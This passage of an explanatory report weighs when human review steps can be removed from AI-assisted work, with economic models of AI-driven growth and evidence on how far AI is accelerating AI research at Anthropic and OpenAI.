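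Low overall error rates can also hide the errors that matter most. Screening finds about six cancers per 1,000 women, so an AI that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time by that count. To show that an AI misses fewer than 5% of cancers, auditors would need to test it on 59 known cancers and find no misses. They would have to draw more than 9,000 mammograms at random to expect that many cancers.

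### What the human step protects

If the claims office removes a ten-minute check that catches one serious error in every 1,000 cases, it saves about 167 hours of work for each error it lets through. That is worthwhile if the error is a payment someone can correct in an hour, but not if a family loses its home before anyone notices. The office could sort cases by the harm a mistake would do as well as by the AI's confidence, and keep checking those with the most at stake.

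People miss errors too, so removing a human step should be judged against what that step actually catches. In MASAI, standard double reading detected 73.8% of the cancers found at screening or before the next round, while AI-supported reading detected 80.5%. Keeping a second reader for every woman would probably have found fewer cancers, even though it seems more cautious.

Legal responsibility can prevent a firm from removing the person even when AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues note that AI tools approved for clinical decisions in the United States usually support a clinician rather than act alone. The Spanish researchers called for more work on the legal questions raised by mammograms that no radiologist has read. If the law requires a named person to approve each case, dividing cases between people and AI doesn't remove that step, though a good AI assessment might shorten it.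 If the law only requires someone to answer for the results, that person could oversee the system and its audits.

The remaining difficulty is keeping people skilled. People who see only hard cases miss the routine ones on which beginners usually learn, and they may lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. But they may also stay more alert, because they find problems more often. In the Spanish study, radiologists would have found about 20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms they read, about three times the usual rate. No study here followed people long enough to show which effect is larger.

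MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which draws on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, warns that workers can use AI to produce convincing work they don't understand. It suggests that employers plant occasional errors and reward staff who notice them. This would test attention, but the report doesn't measure whether it preserves skills.

A firm could also send people a random sample of the cases that AI has closed, without telling them which cases those are. Staff would keep handling routine cases, and the firm would get the clean checks that the audit rule requires. In the claims office with equally long cases, returning 5% of AI's 60 cases would give people three more cases to handle, so human time would fall by 57% instead of 60%. At three cases a day, it would take about 100 working days to show that AI's error rate is below 1%.

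## Effects on firms, economic growth and AI research

The claims office can decide how to divide its own cases, but it also buys software, electricity and legal advice from other firms, which may or may not be getting faster at their work. The bottleneck problem therefore also arises in forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy, with industries and occupations in place of steps.

### Weak links and economic growth

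Aghion, Jones and Jones treat the economy as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. When tasks are complements, automated tasks become cheap and take up a shrinking share of spending, while a growing share goes to tasks that still need labour. Growth then depends more and more on the tasks that improve slowest, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. But growth could become explosive in their model if AI automates every task, both in producing goods and in finding new ideas.

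In that model, neither people nor machines get better at a given task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, let both improve, and they estimate how fast each did so in the United States. A firm in their model gives a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than a person. The switch itself saves nothing because the two costs are equal at that moment, but the firm gains later as the machine improves faster than the person would have.

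To measure this, they asked ChatGPT to list 100–150 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. They call this a "heroic measurement". Combined with official data on output, capital and labour, the answers imply that machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had stopped in 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving, 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would not have happened.

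That result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation proceeded at half the estimated pace, the minimum advantage of machines across private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

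| Elasticity (σ) | AI does all software tasks (2% of GDP) | AI does all cognitive tasks (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive AI for all cognitive work would raise output by just under a fifth. The gain is surprisingly small, partly because the formula assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over stays idle. The formula has the same form as Demirer, Musolff and Yang's limit for a team whose later effort stays fixed. If the displaced workers and their equipment moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, output would rise by about 78%. Few accountants could retrain as electricians in a year, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and grow.

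#### Two projections

To model the long run, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research, and the resulting ideas improve machines and lead to more automation. They run the model at two speeds.

In the first version, machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen in private business since 1950. Annual growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines can eventually do every task or must leave 3% to people.

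In the second version, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth nears 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect something in between.

Both versions use an elasticity of 0.3, so the difference between them comes from how fast machines improve. Weak links delay the acceleration in both, but they stop it only if people must always do some essential tasks. If machines could never do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity at the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

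### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate and Restrepo's long run

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives a much smaller estimate, and weak links have almost nothing to do with it. For modest changes, the gain is approximately:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on them

Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed it would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%, roughly the average of Noy and Zhang's result for writers and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's for support agents. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

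Acemoglu's estimate is small because he used a small share of tasks and modest savings. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of those choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much. The 27% also comes from tools of 2020–2023, so Acemoglu's estimate is a poor guide to what the AI of late 2026 could do.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that with enough computing power AI can do any work a person can. Restrepo separates bottleneck work from accessory work. In Bara's restatement (*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, 2025), work is a bottleneck if, as output grows without limit, either the economy needs ever more of it or each extra hour of it becomes ever more valuable. The economy can keep growing without expanding accessory work. Energy production might be a bottleneck, for instance, and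 live theatre might be accessory.

As computing power grows in Restrepo's model, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the accessory work without limiting growth. A worker's wage approaches the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

This depends on every essential task having a finite computing cost. When Bara assumes that machines can never do some essential physical work, labour keeps a constant share of income. In Bara's numerical example, physical work has a very high but finite computing cost. Labour's share falls to half after about 12 years, once machines can do all the cognitive work, and reaches zero within a century.

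### Evidence from firms and workers

Humlum and Vestergaard matched their Danish surveys to official records of pay and hours. In the 2025 version of the study, chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. Some also had new tasks, including checking, which may explain the claim that half of the time spent on AI goes to managing it. Earnings and recorded hours did not change detectably in any of the 11 occupations, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Only 3–7% of the productivity gains reached workers' pay.

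Someone who finishes early may take on more work for the same pay, so unchanged hours don't mean that the saved time was wasted. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before most people had access to AI agents.

In more recent data, firms report little change from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly less need for labour. An executive could easily miss a 1% effect, so some firms that reported no impact may have had small gains.

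Bottlenecks could explain these results, but so could slow adoption. If half of a firm's staff use AI for a tenth of their hours and work twice as fast during those hours, the firm saves only 2.5% of its labour, even if bottlenecks waste none of the saved time. This example is realistic, since Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that fewer than half of workers use generative AI in most of the occupations where it is used.

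National statistics probably miss some of AI's benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026), who asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The chatbots were worth much more to users than AI companies earned from them, and GDP leaves out most of that difference. But gaps in national statistics can't explain why executives see no change inside their own firms.

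Most executives reported no change in employment. If weak demand were limiting the gains from AI, firms would have cut staff or hours as work got faster. Demand is a more convincing limit in app stores, where many more products compete for about the same total use.

The bottleneck explanation has the best support in software, where adoption is high and much of the gain in code is lost before release. Most other industries lack records that follow work from one stage to the next. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents a model in which total productivity depends especially on tasks that few workers can do, which suggests looking for bottlenecks there. A firm could give everyone a useful tool and still gain little if only two people were qualified to sign off the results. Across the whole economy, slow adoption probably explains more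 of the limited productivity gains so far than bottlenecks do.

### From faster coding to faster AI progress

AI companies are a better place to look for bottlenecks because they already use AI heavily, so slow adoption can't explain much of why productivity gains there might be small. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of the research staff, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

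People still set OpenAI's priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning accounts for very little of what its AI agents write. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in its code and experiments.

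Estimates of how much AI speeds up research staff vary widely. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI let them produce four times as much, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Kwa infers a gain of about 2.5× from the eightfold rise in merged code. Neither figure measures how fast AI itself improves, which also depends on computing power.

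Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from April 2026, gives a way to convert one into the other:

speed of algorithm research = (staff speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

Better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress in this calculation, and larger training runs for the rest. The table assumes that computing power for experiments stays fixed and that training runs keep growing at their usual pace.

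| Staff speedup | Speed of algorithm research | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | 1.27× | 1.18× |
| 2.5× | 1.66× | 1.44× |
| 4× | 2.14× | 1.76× |
| 5.3× | 2.50× | 2.00× |

In April, Redwood Research thought the most likely staff speedup was 1.55×. The exponents are also guesses. With a 4× staff speedup, overall progress would rise by 1.3× if the first exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.55, and by 2.1× if it were 0.7.

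#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on AI progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This was measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

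METR would not be surprised by an acceleration of anywhere from 1.3× to 3×, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by about 1.7×.

| What the estimate describes at Anthropic | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8× | Count of lines |
| Output of research staff, March 2026 | 4× | Staff's own estimates |
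| Output of research staff, mid-2026 | About 2.5× | Kwa's model, from the count of lines |
| Pace of AI progress, October 2026 | About 2× | METR's assessment |
| Part of that pace due to AI | About 1.7× | Lifland and colleagues, from METR's estimates |

The gain in progress is smaller than the gain in code, just as on GitHub the gain in releases is smaller than the gain in code. But a 1.7× gain in the final result, while people still choose the research, is strong evidence against the claim that AI adds little until the last human step disappears. By Redwood Research's formula, a 1.7× gain would require a staff speedup of about 3.7×. The April guess of 1.55× was either too low or soon out of date, since Anthropic's models improved between April and October.

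Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration may also be narrower than one index suggests. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI capability, but those measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

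Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is roughly AI making progress twice as fast as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

#### Choosing what to try

Anthropic's own tests suggest that AI is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. When the company asked Claude Mythos Preview to speed up a small training program, the model achieved a speedup of about 52×, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. However, the goal was fixed in advance, and the starting code left a lot of room for improvement. Progress is harder on code that experts have already optimised. The Decoder reported that AI agents had made only small contributions to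 a public contest to train a small language model faster. METR's interviews with leading contributors indicated that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

To test AI judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction, and had models suggest a next step. An AI judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. AI can help researchers avoid some mistakes, but these results don't support letting it choose every experiment.

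Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue.

### Removing the last human steps

Amdahl's law suggests why full automation could bring a sudden acceleration. Suppose choosing experiments and judging results take 10% of researchers' time, and AI does everything else 100 times faster. Research then goes 9.2 times faster. If the human share falls to 1%, research goes 50 times faster, and if it falls to zero, 100 times faster. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few steps, as in Trammell's model of linked tasks.

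Faster research would also produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Lifland and colleagues now think AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

That would not guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as one that continues even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. They estimate that this requires each one-point rise in the ECI to increase research effort by at least 15%. In their calculation, 15% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which raises the ECI by about one more point and starts the next round. Below 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

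To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. If the older model had no effect on staff productivity and the newer one quadrupled it, productivity would have risen about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold.

The estimate of 9% per point could be too high or too low. It could be too high because it treats staff productivity as if it were total research effort. By Redwood Research's formula, a fourfold staff speedup raises total effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point. The estimate could be too low for recent points because the benefit probably didn't grow evenly. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent rate was 19% per point.

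The threshold is also uncertain because it is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of ten times. With the same growth in research effort, the higher estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%. The calculation also predates METR's assessment, so it is weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration is still far off.

### Computing power as the next bottleneck

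If AI did all the researchers' work, experiments would still need chips and time to run. Redwood Research's formula assumes an elasticity of 1 between researchers' work and computing power, so faster researchers always help. With a lower elasticity, a fixed supply of computing power limits how much research can speed up. The table shows this limit for unlimited research labour, with the formula's weight of 0.45 on computing power unchanged.

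| Elasticity between research labour and computing power | Limit on algorithm research | Limit on overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 0.5 | 2.2× | 1.8× |
| 0.75 | 11× | 7.6× |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

If AI already speeds up overall progress by 1.7×, it is very hard to defend an elasticity here as low as the 0.25 estimated for software. At an elasticity of 0.5, removing every remaining human step would raise the speedup only from 1.7× to 1.8×. At 0.75, the increase could be dramatic. The case for a sudden acceleration therefore depends at least as much on this elasticity as on whether AI learns to choose experiments well.

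Davidson (2026) similarly argues in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speedup without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

Direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power are inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated that the two inputs were close substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

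An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved other experiments onto about 85% of the freed chips. They evidently had useful work waiting, although this doesn't show how much faster research would go with more chips.

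Some better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. If so, automated researchers could discover them quickly but would have to wait for bigger data centres to benefit from them. Cunningham and Whitfill write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year. So if chips became the bottleneck, AI progress would continue at a pace set by how fast companies could build and pay for data centres.
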